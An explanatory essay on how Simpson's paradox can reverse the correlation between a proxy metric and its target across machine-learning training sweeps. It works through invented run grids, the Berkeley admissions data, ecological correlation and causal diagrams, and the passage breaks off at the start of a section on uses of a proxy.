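# Simpson's paradox in machine-learning sweeps: when pooling runs reverses the link between a proxy and its target

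## Proxies, sweeps and Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, an association between two variables emerges, disappears or changes sign when one divides a population into groups (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Simpson's Paradox*, 2021). Most textbook cases concern patients, applicants or voters, but it also occurs in machine learning, where the population is a collection of trained models and the two variables are an easily obtained measurement and the result researchers hope to predict from it.

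The target is the outcome researchers care about, such as a network's accuracy on test data or the quality of a trained policy (the rule by which an agent picks its actions). The proxy is an easier measurement used in its place. Researchers use proxies mostly for practical reasons. Training a large model to the end can take weeks, so a team comparing a hundred configurations would rather judge them by the error early in training or by the score of a much smaller model. Other targets can be measured only after further work. A reward model, for instance, is a network that scores outputs so that a second network can learn from the scores, and its quality becomes clear only after someone has trained the second network. A few targets, such as accuracy on the data that users will supply next year, are impossible to observe when the decision is made. Theorists also study proxies because a property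 of the trained weights that closely tracks test accuracy may help explain why some networks generalize (do well on data outside the training set) better than others.

Before relying on a proxy, researchers usually check it against the target on models where measuring both is practical. They train many models, plot proxy against target with one point per model, and compute a single correlation coefficient over all the points. They treat a coefficient near +1 or −1 as evidence for the proxy, and use its sign to decide whether to raise or lower the proxy.

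### A sweep of nine runs

The models in such a check typically come from a sweep, a set of training runs that differ in chosen settings. Each setting that varies is an axis, and the runs that share one value of an axis form a stratum. Suppose a team trains nine image classifiers, one for each combination of three depths (numbers of layers) and three learning rates (step sizes for adjusting the weights during training). Each cell below gives an invented proxy score, then test accuracy.

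| Depth | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 1; 72% | 2; 71% | 3; 70% |
| 8 layers | 4; 76% | 5; 75% | 6; 74% |
| 16 layers | 7; 80% | 8; 79% | 9; 78% |

Three correlation coefficients are in common use. Pearson's is the covariance of proxy and target (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is +1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and −1 when they lie on a falling one. Spearman's is the Pearson coefficient of the ranks, so it is +1 whenever the target always rises with the proxy, even along a curve. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of runs that proxy and target put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders (ties need a correction).

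The pooled correlations, computed over all nine runs without regard to strata, are 0.84 for Pearson's coefficient, 0.80 for Spearman's and 0.50 for Kendall's tau. The value of tau comes from 36 pairs of runs, of which 27 agree and 9 disagree. The proxy looks good on all three measures, and higher proxy values appear to go with better results on the target.

Yet at each of the three depths, accuracy falls as the proxy rises, and the within-stratum correlation, measured among runs of the same depth, is −1. The nine disagreeing pairs are exactly the pairs of equal depth. The between-stratum correlation, which compares the strata's mean proxy (2, 5 and 8) with their mean accuracy (71%, 75% and 79%), is +1. If we group the same runs by learning rate instead, proxy and accuracy rise together in every stratum, so pooling does not reverse the link.

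### Admissions at Berkeley

The best-known real case has the same structure. In 1975, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell published an analysis of fall 1973 graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university had admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants, a gap too large to be due to chance. But each department made its own admissions decisions. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments, which together received over a third of the applications.

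| Department | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

In the bottom row, men's admission rate is 15 percentage points higher than women's. Yet no single department shows a gap in men's favour of more than four points, and four of the six admitted women at a higher rate. The overall gap arises because most women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Departments A and B admitted well over half of their applicants, and 1,385 of the 2,691 men applied there, compared with only 133 of the 1,835 women.

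Freedman and colleagues remove this difference by averaging the departmental rates with the same weights for both sexes, each department counting in proportion to its total number of applicants. The average comes to 39% for men and 43% for women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, who corrected for department across the whole campus, likewise found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women. In the vocabulary of sweeps, sex stands where the proxy would stand, admission is the target and department the stratum. (Whether department is the right thing to hold fixed is a causal question, and the table alone cannot settle it.)

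The Berkeley admissions data are an imperfect example of Simpson's paradox because departments C and E favoured men. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the paradox with a stylized version that has two faculties. Women are admitted at a higher rate than men in both faculties (97% against 91% in one, 33% against 20% in the other) but at a lower rate overall (78% against 84%).

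### How the paradox got its name

*Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) follows the usual history in crediting Karl Pearson (1899) and Udny Yule (1903) with early mentions of similar effects, Edward Simpson with a technical paper in 1951, and Colin Blyth with introducing the name in 1972. The four described slightly different things, and the differences affect how to read a scatter plot of training runs.

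Pearson concluded, in a passage reproduced on the lecture slide *Pearson's Shock*, that "a mixture of heterogeneous groups" will show some correlation even if none of the groups shows any by itself. He called such correlation spurious. Yule worked through an example on inheritance. Suppose half of all fathers and sons have some trait but only a tenth of mothers and daughters do, and that within each line, a parent's having the trait has no bearing on whether the child has it. Mixing the two records in equal parts makes the trait look inherited, because about 43% of the children of parents with the trait have it themselves, against 30% of children in general.

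In Simpson's medical example, pooling hides an association that appears among both men and women. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces his numbers, in which 20 of 40 treated patients and 6 of 12 untreated patients recover. Both rates are 50%, so the treatment appears to have no effect. But among men, about 61% recover with treatment and 57% without, and among women, 44% recover with treatment and 40% without.

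Simpson also noticed that whether to read the combined figures depends on how the data came about, a point later readers often missed. According to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), he kept the numbers in the same table but relabelled it to describe playing cards, some of them dirty, and observed that the combined figures were now the sensible ones to read.

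None of these three described a change of sign. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, traces that to a 1934 logic textbook by Cohen and Nagel and then to Blyth. In Blyth's version, the one most people now have in mind, an event can be less likely under one condition than under its opposite, although it is at least as likely under that condition in each of the two groups that make up the whole. Curated SQL's *Simpson's Paradox Explained* quotes a passage in which Blyth credits G. W. Haggstrom with a continuous form of the paradox. In Haggstrom's version, the data form short, steeply falling line segments, each higher than the one to its left, so the whole looks like a rising line. A plot of the nine runs above would look like that, with one segment per depth.

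### Three patterns

A pooled correlation can misrepresent the strata in three ways. In an aggregation reversal, the pooled correlation has the opposite sign to the correlation within the strata, as in the nine runs grouped by depth. In a vanishing association, which is Yule's case, the pooled correlation disappears within the strata. This is a less serious problem for a proxy than a reversal, because within a stratum the proxy is uninformative about the target rather than misleading. With mixed signs, the correlation is positive in some strata and negative in others, so the strata share no single sign that the pooled correlation could reverse.

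The pooled coefficient is nearly useless for telling these cases apart. Suppose the nine proxy scores stay the same, but the accuracies at 4 layers are 70%, 73% and 70%, with the same pattern four points higher at 8 layers and eight points higher at 16. Pearson's coefficient is then zero at every depth, but the pooled value is 0.87. If we instead take the original accuracies and reverse their order only at 16 layers, so that accuracy there rises with the proxy, the coefficients by depth are −1, −1 and +1, and the pooled value is 0.89. The original reversal gave 0.84. A reader who saw only the pooled figure would probably rate the three proxies as equally good.

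The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines association reversal more broadly than a change of sign, to include Yule's case and Simpson's medical example. It also describes a still more general "amalgamation paradox", in which the pooled association is stronger, or weaker, than that of every subgroup. A proxy that correlates with its target at 0.3 within each depth and at 0.9 overall would qualify. The pooled correlation has the right sign, but the proxy's apparent accuracy comes largely from differences between depths.

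Mixed signs across subgroups are often mistaken for a reversal. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the paradox as requiring that no subgroup share the direction of the aggregate. The six Berkeley departments don't meet that definition, though the paper lists Berkeley among the classic examples. The distinction matters in a sweep. After a true reversal, one can at least use the proxy within a stratum by flipping its sign. With mixed signs, one has to know which stratum a new run belongs to, and if the sweep didn't cover that stratum, the sign is unknown.

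### What a wrong sign costs

Suppose the team with the nine runs has a memory budget that fixes depth at 8 layers, so it can choose only the learning rate. Relying on the pooled correlation of 0.84, it picks the rate with the highest proxy score and gets 74% accuracy, the lowest of the three results at that depth. The pooled correlation would have been a useful guide if the team could change depth, because deeper networks in this sweep have both higher scores and higher accuracy. It is misleading for choosing the learning rate at a fixed depth.

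The opposite mistake, rejecting a useful proxy, is harder to notice. A proxy may track the target at every depth while differences between depths cancel the relation in the pooled data. Similarly, the treatment in Simpson's example helped both men and women but appeared to have no effect when their data were combined. A team that screens proxies by pooled correlation would drop such a proxy and probably never look at it again.

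Lerman (2017), in *Computational Social Scientist Beware*, describes Twitter data in which, past a certain point, users overall seemed less likely to share information the more of their friends had already posted it. Among users who followed similar numbers of people, however, each further exposure made sharing more likely. Those who followed many accounts saw more repetitions but responded less to everything. Lerman warns that a policy based on the aggregate trend can suppress the behaviour it was meant to encourage.

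Intuition is a poor guide to these reversals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a survey in which only 12% of university students recognized that the direction of an inequality between ratios in two subgroups doesn't determine its direction in the combined group. Pearl distinguishes the reversal, which is arithmetic, from the paradox, which is people's surprise at it. He attributes the surprise to a habit of reading associations as causes.

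In simulations by Pavlides and Perlman, which the encyclopedia also cites, the probability of an association reversal in a randomly generated table was below 3%. That figure is of doubtful use for sweeps, which are not random tables. A reversal needs an axis that shifts both the proxy and the target. Researchers vary depth or parameter count because they expect it to change the target, and many proxies computed from a network's weights or activations also change with its size.

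## The arithmetic of a reversal

An axis that shifts both proxy and target can reverse their correlation because the pooled covariance is the sum of two parts, one from differences between strata and one from differences among runs in the same stratum. When the two parts have opposite signs, the one with the larger magnitude sets the sign of the pooled correlation.

### Splitting the covariance

Write X for the proxy and Y for the target. A run's distance from the overall mean of X has two components:

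X − overall mean = (X − stratum mean) + (stratum mean − overall mean)

The same holds for Y. The covariance is the average, over all runs, of the X distance times the Y distance, and multiplying out the two sums gives four products. Two of them pair a within-stratum distance in one variable with a between-stratum distance in the other. Both average to zero, because every run in a stratum has the same stratum mean, while the runs' distances from that mean sum to zero. This leaves the law of total covariance:

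cov(X, Y) = C_between + C_within

Here C_between is the covariance of the stratum means, with each stratum weighted by its number of runs, and C_within is the average over all runs of the product of a run's deviations in X and Y from its stratum means. Replacing Y with X splits the variance of X in the same way. Statisticians write η_X² (eta squared) for the share of X's variance that lies between strata, so 1 − η_X² is the share within them.

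Let σ_X be the standard deviation of X over all runs. The stratum means then have standard deviation η_X σ_X, so C_between equals r_between times η_X σ_X times η_Y σ_Y. The within-stratum distances have standard deviation √(1 − η_X²) σ_X, which gives C_within a similar form. Dividing everything by σ_X σ_Y yields the pooled correlation:

r = η_X η_Y r_between + √((1 − η_X²)(1 − η_Y²)) r_within

Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, a study of what happens to geographical data when analysts average them over zones, proves this identity for any grouping and derives the exact condition for a reversal. Provided both variables vary within strata as well as between them, the pooled and within-stratum correlations have opposite signs if and only if r_between and r_within have opposite signs and

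η_X η_Y |r_between| > √((1 − η_X²)(1 − η_Y²)) |r_within|

The proof is short because a sum of two numbers with opposite signs has the sign of the one with the larger absolute value. If the two terms are equal in absolute value, they cancel. Huang uses this cancellation to explain the hidden treatment effect in Simpson's medical example.

The formula computes r_within from all the within-stratum distances together, so r_within can be negative even when some strata have a positive correlation. The earlier mixed-sign example, with an r_within of −0.33 and a positive pooled correlation, meets the condition for a reversal even though its deepest networks follow the pooled trend.

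### Nine runs at three sizes

Suppose a team trains a small, a medium and a large model, each under three training settings. Each cell lists an invented proxy score followed by test accuracy.

| Size | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1; 51% | 2; 51% | 3; 48% | 2; 50% |
| Medium | 3; 61% | 4; 61% | 5; 58% | 4; 60% |
| Large | 5; 71% | 6; 71% | 7; 68% | 6; 70% |

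The overall means are 4 for the proxy and 60% for accuracy. At every size, the proxy scores differ from that size's mean by −1, 0 and +1, and the accuracies differ from theirs by +1, +1 and −2 percentage points. The products of these differences are −1, 0 and −2, which average −1, so C_within is −1. The size means differ from the overall means by −2, 0 and +2 for the proxy and by −10, 0 and +10 percentage points for accuracy. The products are 20, 0 and 20, which average 13.33, so C_between is 13.33. The variances are calculated in the same way.

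| | Proxy variance | Target variance | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between sizes | 2.67 | 66.67 | 13.33 |
| Within sizes | 0.67 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| Total | 3.33 | 68.67 | 12.33 |

Dividing each covariance by the square root of the product of the variances in its row gives a correlation of 1 between strata, −0.87 within strata and 0.82 pooled. Differences between sizes account for 80% of the proxy's variance (2.67/3.33) and 97% of the target's (66.67/68.67). The weights in the identity are therefore 0.881 for the between term and 0.076 for the within term, and 0.881 × 1 + 0.076 × (−0.866) is 0.815, which matches the pooled correlation.

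Because the second weight is small, we can infer little about the strata from the pooled correlation. With these variances and a linear relationship within each size, the pooled correlation would be 0.80 if the proxy ranked runs of the same size in exactly the wrong order, and 0.96 if it ranked them perfectly.

Regression slopes obey a simpler rule. The slope of the target on the proxy is their covariance divided by the variance of the proxy, and dividing the law of total covariance by that variance gives

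pooled slope = η_X² × between slope + (1 − η_X²) × within slope

In the grid, accuracy rises by 5 points per unit of proxy from one size to the next (13.33/2.67) and falls by 1.5 points per unit within a size (−1/0.67). The pooled slope is a weighted average of the two, 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1.5) = 3.7. The weights depend only on the proxy's variance, 80% of which lies between sizes and 20% within them. With these two slopes, the pooled slope is positive when more than 23% of that variance lies between sizes.

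The slope weights sum to 1, so the pooled slope always lies between the within-stratum and between-stratum slopes. The weights in the correlation identity sum to 1 only if η_X and η_Y are equal; otherwise they sum to less than 1. The pooled correlation can therefore be weaker than both of its components, which is one form of the amalgamation paradox. For example, if both component correlations are 0.9, but 90% of the proxy's variance and only 10% of the target's lies between strata, the weights are 0.3 each and the pooled correlation is 0.54.

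### Wide ranges and added sizes

Suppose the pattern inside each size stays fixed and only the gap d in mean proxy score between neighbouring sizes changes. The original grid has d = 2. Let mean accuracy rise by 5d points from one size to the next, so that the size means stay on the same line. Then C_within remains −1, and C_between is (10/3)d².

| Gap d | C_between | Proxy variance between sizes | Target variance between sizes | Pooled r |
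|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | −0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 20% | 68% | −0.07 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 50% | 89% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 13.33 | 80% | 97% | 0.82 |
| 4 | 53.33 | 94% | 99% | 0.95 |

A modest difference between sizes is enough to change the sign. It changes at a gap of about 0.55, where neighbouring sizes differ by less than 3 points of accuracy and their proxy scores overlap almost completely.

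Doubling the gap quadruples C_between, because the proxy means and the target means both move twice as far. Sweeps over a wide range of scales are therefore more prone to reversals. If the mean proxy and mean target both change in proportion to the logarithm of parameter count, three evenly spaced sizes covering a factor of 10,000 have four times the between-size covariance of three covering a factor of 100, while the effect of the training settings may be no larger. A wider range increases C_between only if the proxy shifts with size, and it produces a reversal only if the between-size and within-size correlations have opposite signs. If the signs agree, a wider range makes the proxy look better than it is at any one size.

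Adding a model size can flip the sign of the pooled correlation even though no existing run changes. With only the small models, the correlation in the grid is −0.87. Adding the medium models, which have the same falling pattern, brings it to +0.60, and adding the large ones brings it to +0.82. The proxy works equally badly at every size, but a team that extended its sweep in this way might conclude that it starts to work at larger scale. The spread of the sizes matters more than their number. If the team drops the medium models, the pooled correlation rises to +0.87.

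### Why ranks do not help

Pearson's coefficient gives most weight to points far from the mean, but using ranks instead changes little for the nine runs. Spearman's coefficient is 0.77 over all runs and −0.87 within each size.

Kendall's tau shows why. The proxy and target put 25 of the 36 pairs of runs in the same order and 6 in opposite orders, while 2 pairs tie on the proxy and 3 on the target. Tau-b, the usual version for data with ties, divides the difference of 19 by √(34 × 33), where 34 pairs are untied on the proxy and 33 on the target, giving 0.57. Within a single size, two of the three pairs are in opposite orders and one ties on the target, so tau-b is −2/√(3 × 2), or −0.82. All 25 agreeing pairs compare models of different sizes. In a balanced sweep of m sizes with n runs each, the share of pairs that have the same size is only (n − 1)/(mn − 1), which is a quarter here and a seventh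 with five sizes of three runs.

Spearman's coefficient is a Pearson correlation of ranks, so the identity applies to it too. After ranking, 82% of the proxy's variance and 92% of the target's still lies between sizes. *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations* (Tu, Li and Shepherd, 2024) gives a general version, in which the total rank correlation is approximately a weighted sum of the between-cluster and within-cluster rank correlations. The weights depend on how similar the ranks of two members of the same cluster tend to be. If that similarity is 0.5 for both variables, the total is the average of the two parts; if it is high, the between-cluster part gets most of the weight. Tu and colleagues favour ranks because they are less sensitive to extreme values and do not depend on the choice of scale, but neither advantage is relevant to a reversal.

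Using ranks limits the effect of large gaps between strata, because once strata no longer overlap, moving them further apart changes no ranks. But the pooled rank correlation can still be strongly positive. Suppose m sizes do not overlap on either variable, each has many runs, the size means rise together, and within each size the proxy order is the exact reverse of the target order. Spearman's coefficient is then about 1 − 2/m² and Kendall's tau about 1 − 2/m. With three sizes these are 0.78 and 0.33; with ten they are 0.98 and 0.80. Tau therefore offers some protection in a sweep with few sizes and many runs at each, but very little in a sweep with many sizes.

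### Ecological correlation

The same identity also applies to a problem in sociology. In the first half of the twentieth century, sociologists often had only percentages for districts or states, and used correlations between those percentages to draw conclusions about people. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, called a correlation between group figures an ecological correlation and compared it with the correlation among individuals, using 1930 United States census data on people aged ten and over.

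| Pair of traits | Nine regions | States | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black and being illiterate | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.203 |
| Being foreign-born and being illiterate | −0.619 | −0.526 | 0.118 |

The sign changes in the second row. About 10% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3% of the native-born, but immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born were unusually literate. In 2011 Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data and corrected the −0.526 to −0.46, which is still negative.

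An ecological correlation is a between-stratum correlation, with people as the runs and regions as the strata. In the immigration figures, unlike the nine training runs, the pooled correlation over individuals is positive although the between term is negative, so by the identity the within term must be positive and larger in magnitude. People within a region varied a great deal, and differences between regional averages made up only a small part of the total variance. In Huang's example of how misleading averages can be in such a case, 10% of each variable's variance lies between groups, r_between is 0.9 and r_within is 0.1, and the pooled correlation is only 0.18. When the between and within terms have opposite signs, the pooled correlation is misleading about the strata if the between term dominates, and the averages are misleading about individuals if the within term dominates.

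Researchers who average the runs of each model size before correlating proxy and target are computing an ecological correlation. Averaging removes the within term. In the nine-run grid, it leaves three points with a correlation of 1, even though the proxy misorders the runs within every size.

Robinson solved the identity for the between term and showed that the ecological and individual correlations can be equal only if the within-area correlation is at least as strong as the individual one. He thought this rare, because correlations are usually no stronger in homogeneous groups than in the whole population. He also explained why larger areas give stronger ecological correlations, as happens in both rows when going from states to regions. Merging areas makes each one more varied, which lowers the share of variance between areas and raises the within-area correlation. According to Robinson,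 the lower between-area share raises the ecological correlation considerably more than the higher within-area correlation reduces it.

Huang bounds how much averaging within groups can change the correlation. If a and b are the fractions of the two variables' variances that lie within groups, and s is √((1 − a)(1 − b)), the correlation of the averages differs from the pooled correlation r by at most (|r|(1 − s) + √(ab))/s. For the nine runs, the bound is 0.20 and the actual difference is 0.18. When little of either variance lies within groups, the bound is small, so averaging is a fairly safe way to summarize the pooled data. The bound does not limit how far the correlation of the averages can be from the correlation at a given size.

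### Restricted range

Robinson's remark about homogeneous groups points to a harmless reason why a correlation may be weaker within strata than overall. Suppose a single straight line links proxy and target at every size, with the same random scatter around it, and the pooled correlation is 0.9. If 80% of the proxy's variance lies between sizes, the correlation among runs of one size is 0.68. If 95% does, it is 0.42. The line is the same in both cases, but runs of one size have similar proxy scores, so the scatter is large relative to the differences in the target that the proxy could predict. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

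It follows that a drop from 0.9 to 0.4 isn't enough to convict a proxy of tracking size alone. The slopes help to tell the cases apart. Under restriction of range the within slope equals the between slope, here and in the pooled data, whereas a proxy that merely tracks size has a within slope near zero. And since the two slopes are equal, restriction of range by itself cannot produce a true reversal. In the nine-run grid the slopes are 5 and −1.5, so range is not the explanation. (In a small sample, scatter can still give the estimated within slope the wrong sign, particularly if the proxy hardly varies within a size.)

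The same reasoning applies to a proxy tested at only one size. A weak correlation there may result from a narrow range of scores, and the proxy may still be useful for comparing models that differ more.

### Groups chosen after seeing the data

The identity holds for any way of dividing the runs. As in the earlier grid, grouping by training setting removes the reversal. The correlation is +1 within each setting and −0.87 between the settings' means. The two terms have swapped because size and setting have purely additive effects in this grid. Both groupings come from the design of the sweep.

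Other groupings have no such basis. There are 280 ways to divide nine runs into three groups of three, and anyone who searches them can find some odd results. The following division puts one model of each size in every group.

| Group | Runs (proxy; accuracy) | Mean proxy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1; 51%, 5; 58%, 7; 68% | 4.33 | 59% |
| 2 | 3; 48%, 3; 61%, 6; 71% | 4.00 | 60% |
| 3 | 2; 51%, 4; 61%, 5; 71% | 3.67 | 61% |

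The group means have a correlation of exactly −1, though the pooled correlation is 0.82.

Huang proves that such freedom has no limit in large populations. If one may look at the data while drawing the groups, then for three or more groups, of any chosen relative sizes, some division gives the group means any correlation from −1 to +1. The correlation among individuals places no constraint on the result. With two groups the correlation can only be +1 or −1, since two points always lie on a line, and one can obtain either. (The same goes for a sweep with only two model sizes, whose between-stratum correlation is ±1 however poor the proxy, unless the two sizes have the same mean proxy or mean target.)

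The theorem assumes that the variances are finite, that the two variables are not exactly linearly related, and that the population is atomless, meaning that, like land area, it can be divided into parts of any size. A set of training runs is not atomless, so one can only approximate the chosen value, and the approximation may be poor if the runs are few. In a numerical check with two million units, three groups and an individual-level correlation of 0.6, Huang aimed for group correlations of −0.95, 0 and 0.95, among other targets, and obtained −0.943, 0.013 and 0.952. A second simulation had only 400 small areas, which Huang merged into 20 connected zones. The individual-level correlation was 0.35, and the zone correlations ranged from −0.95 to +1.00.

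The proof starts with groups that each have the same distribution as the population, so their means are equal. It then slightly increases each group's share of the units that move its mean in the desired direction. This step assigns fractions of units to groups, but a theorem about atomless populations guarantees that some division into whole units has the same group sizes and means. The changes can be arbitrarily small, so group means can be strongly correlated even when the groups barely differ. In the division above, only 2% of the proxy's variance and 1% of the target's lies between groups. By the identity, such small shares leave the within-group correlation close to the pooled value, at 0.84. Reporting the variance shares next to a between-stratum correlation would show when it comes from groups that barely differ.

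A different kind of search can also produce a reversal within groups. In *Viewing Simpson's Paradox*, Wijayatunga (2018) argues that for two yes-or-no variables, unless one determines the other, it is always possible to define a third that reverses their association in both of its groups. In a sweep, six runs might have proxy and target scores of (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 4), (4, 3), (5, 6) and (6, 5). Their pooled correlation is 0.83, but grouping them by the sum of their two scores gives three pairs, each with a correlation of −1. A team could create such a reversal by accident if it sorted its runs into quality tiers using a score that combined proxy and target.

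Wijayatunga concludes that a paradox of this kind depends on whether the third variable has a real meaning in its field. Sweeps have an advantage here because researchers choose sizes, depths and learning rates before training, so strata defined by these axes cannot have been fitted to the results. But a team can still fit its choice of axis to the results by trying several and reporting only the one that reverses the correlation. For maps whose zones were drawn or selected with the data in view, Huang recommends going back to the individual-level data or reporting the results over many admissible zonings. The equivalent for a sweep is to plot the individual runs and give the within-stratum correlation for every axis.

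The same reversal along several axes may still be one finding. Yang and colleagues call two instances of the paradox redundant if, for example, two attributes divide the records into identical groups. They found that between 20% and 48% of the instances in the real datasets they searched were redundant. If a sweep uses one parameter count per depth, and deeper networks have more parameters, grouping by depth and grouping by parameter count give the same strata, so the second reversal adds no evidence to the first.

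## Which correlation answers which question

Because the arithmetic is equally valid for every grouping of a sweep, the choice between the pooled and the within-stratum correlation depends on what the proxy is for and how the proxy, target and axis came to be related. A causal diagram shows these relations as arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that A influences B.

### One table, three diagrams

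Pearl illustrates the reversal with 80 invented patients, half of whom take a drug. The table below uses his numbers, with training runs in place of patients and a high proxy score in place of the drug. A run succeeds if its target passes some threshold.

| Runs | High proxy | Low proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 18 of 30 succeed (60%) | 7 of 10 succeed (70%) |
| Group 2 | 2 of 10 succeed (20%) | 9 of 30 succeed (30%) |
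| All | 20 of 40 succeed (50%) | 16 of 40 succeed (40%) |

High-proxy runs do 10 percentage points better overall and 10 points worse in each group. Whether raising a run's proxy score would help depends on what the groups are. (The three readings below assume that nothing outside the diagram influences both proxy and target.)

Suppose group 1 contains large models and group 2 small ones. Size influences both proxy and target, so it is a confounder, and the diagram contains the path proxy ← size → target. High-proxy runs do better overall only because three quarters of them are large, against one quarter of the low-proxy runs. Each size accounts for half of all runs, so we weight the two sizes equally and get success rates of 40% for high-proxy runs and 50% for low-proxy runs. Raising the proxy would lower the success rate by 10 percentage points, as the figures within each size group suggest.

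Now suppose the proxy is an early-training score, and a scheduler gives long training to runs that look promising. Group 1 contains the runs with long training. Training length is then a mediator, on the path proxy → training length → target. A high early score raises the chance of long training from 25% to 75%, and the benefit of longer training outweighs the 10-point loss at each length. A change that raised the early score would raise the success rate from 40% to 50%, so the pooled figure is correct. Stratifying by length would remove the main route by which the proxy affects the target. The within-stratum figure measures a narrower effect, that of a high early score if every run trained for the same time.

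Finally, suppose group 1 contains the models that a lab released. With the same numbers, the lab released 90% of successful high-proxy runs and 60% of unsuccessful ones, and 44% of successful low-proxy runs and 13% of unsuccessful ones. Proxy and target both influence release, so release is a collider (proxy → release ← target). The pooled figure is again correct, and the negative association in each group comes from sorting the runs by release.

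All three diagrams can produce identical numbers, so no statistical test on the table can distinguish them. This is the core of Pearl's argument that data alone are not enough to decide whether to stratify. He credits Lindley and Novick (1981) with showing that, for the same data, the combined table can be the right one to use in one context and the separate tables in another. In their medical example the third variable is gender, which treatment does not affect, while in their agricultural example it is plant height, which depends on the variety planted.

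A vanishing association is just as ambiguous, because a common cause and a mediator can each produce one, as Sprenger and Weinberger point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits, the subnetworks that researchers identify as carrying out a task, in five language models of different sizes. Two measurements of these circuits have a correlation of 0.96 over all models but only 0.01 on average within a model. Size can't be a mediator here, because developers choose it before anyone can measure a model's circuits. But size changes along with baseline performance and other properties, and five models are too few to separate their effects.

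Release date can also be a confounder. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) discusses the finding that newer model families need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could explain this, but developers have also increasingly tuned their training data to resemble benchmark tasks. Release date is therefore linked to both architecture and score, so a correlation between the two across published models can't separate these explanations.

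### The back-door criterion

Pearl's back-door criterion generalizes these cases. A path is any chain of arrows connecting proxy and target, whichever way the arrows point. Stratifying by a set of variables gives the causal effect of the proxy on the target if none of those variables is a consequence of the proxy and together they block every path that begins with an arrow into the proxy. Holding a confounder fixed blocks the path through it. A collider already blocks the path through it, and holding the collider or one of its consequences fixed opens that path.

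Stratifying by a variable can mislead even if the variable was settled before training. Suppose a lab reserves its newest chips for runs with long contexts and for runs by its most experienced team. Context length influences the proxy, and the team's experience influences the target. The path is proxy ← context length → chips ← experience → target, with chips as a collider. If an analyst compares only runs on the newest chips, the short-context runs will mostly come from the experienced team, which creates a link between proxy and target. Pearl uses a diagram of this shape to show that holding a variable fixed can be a mistake even when it precedes the treatment.

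If stratifying by the axis blocks one confounding path but an unmeasured common cause leaves another open, both the pooled and the within-stratum correlation give a biased estimate of the effect.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues dispute that the paradox is about causes. In their example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are two bags of marbles. In each bag, the big marbles have a higher ratio of red to blue than the small ones, but when both bags are poured into one box, the small marbles have the higher ratio. The reversal is surprising even though it involves no causation. This is a good objection to Pearl's account of why people find reversals surprising, but not to his stratification rule, which is meant for estimating an effect. Sprenger and Weinberger make a similar distinction when they write that questions about how to proceed make sense only given the kind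 of inference one wants to draw.

### Berkson's paradox

Berkson's paradox is the association that appears when one holds a collider fixed. Joseph Berkson described it in hospital data in 1946. People enter hospital because they are ill, so a patient without one condition is more likely than an average person to have some other, and unrelated diseases can look negatively associated. Pearl gives the example of two independent coin tosses. If we learn that at least one coin landed tails, a head on the first guarantees a tail on the second.

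Choosing which models to release can create a correlation between proxy and target, as hospital admission can among Berkson's patients. Suppose a lab trains nine models, one for each combination of proxy score 1, 2 or 3 and target score 1, 2 or 3. Across all nine, the correlation is zero. The lab releases the six models whose scores add up to at least 4. Among these the correlation is −0.5, because a released model with a poor proxy score must have a good target score. Among the three withheld models it is also −0.5. An analyst who stratified by release status would find a negative correlation in both groups that was entirely an artefact of the release rule.

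The withheld models are usually missing from the data, so the analyst cannot calculate the pooled correlation. König and colleagues treat the decision to publish as a collider in studies of public models. They cite evidence that some labs privately test many variants on a benchmark and publish only the best score, which makes these labs' training choices look better than they are.

Matching models by loss can have the same effect. In a grid of two model sizes and two amounts of training data, suppose a proxy rises only with size and a target, such as recall of rare facts, rises only with data. The proxy and target are uncorrelated over the four runs. Loss falls with both size and data, so the small model with more data may have the same loss as the large model with less. Comparing only these two gives a correlation of −1. Researchers often match models by loss to make a comparison fair, but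 when size and data both reduce loss, matching makes them negatively correlated among the models compared.

Groups defined by a result can also mislead when the grading changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives verbal scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, for students grouped by their high-school grades. The overall average rose from 501 in 1992 to 516 in 2002, yet the average fell in every group, such as from 619 to 607 among students with an A+. Grade inflation can cause this. When the best B students start to receive an A−, they lower the average of both the group they leave and the group they join. Sorting models into quality tiers by a standard that drifts over time could produce the same pattern.

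### Four uses of a proxy

The back-door criterion is for estimating effects, but researchers often want only a prediction.

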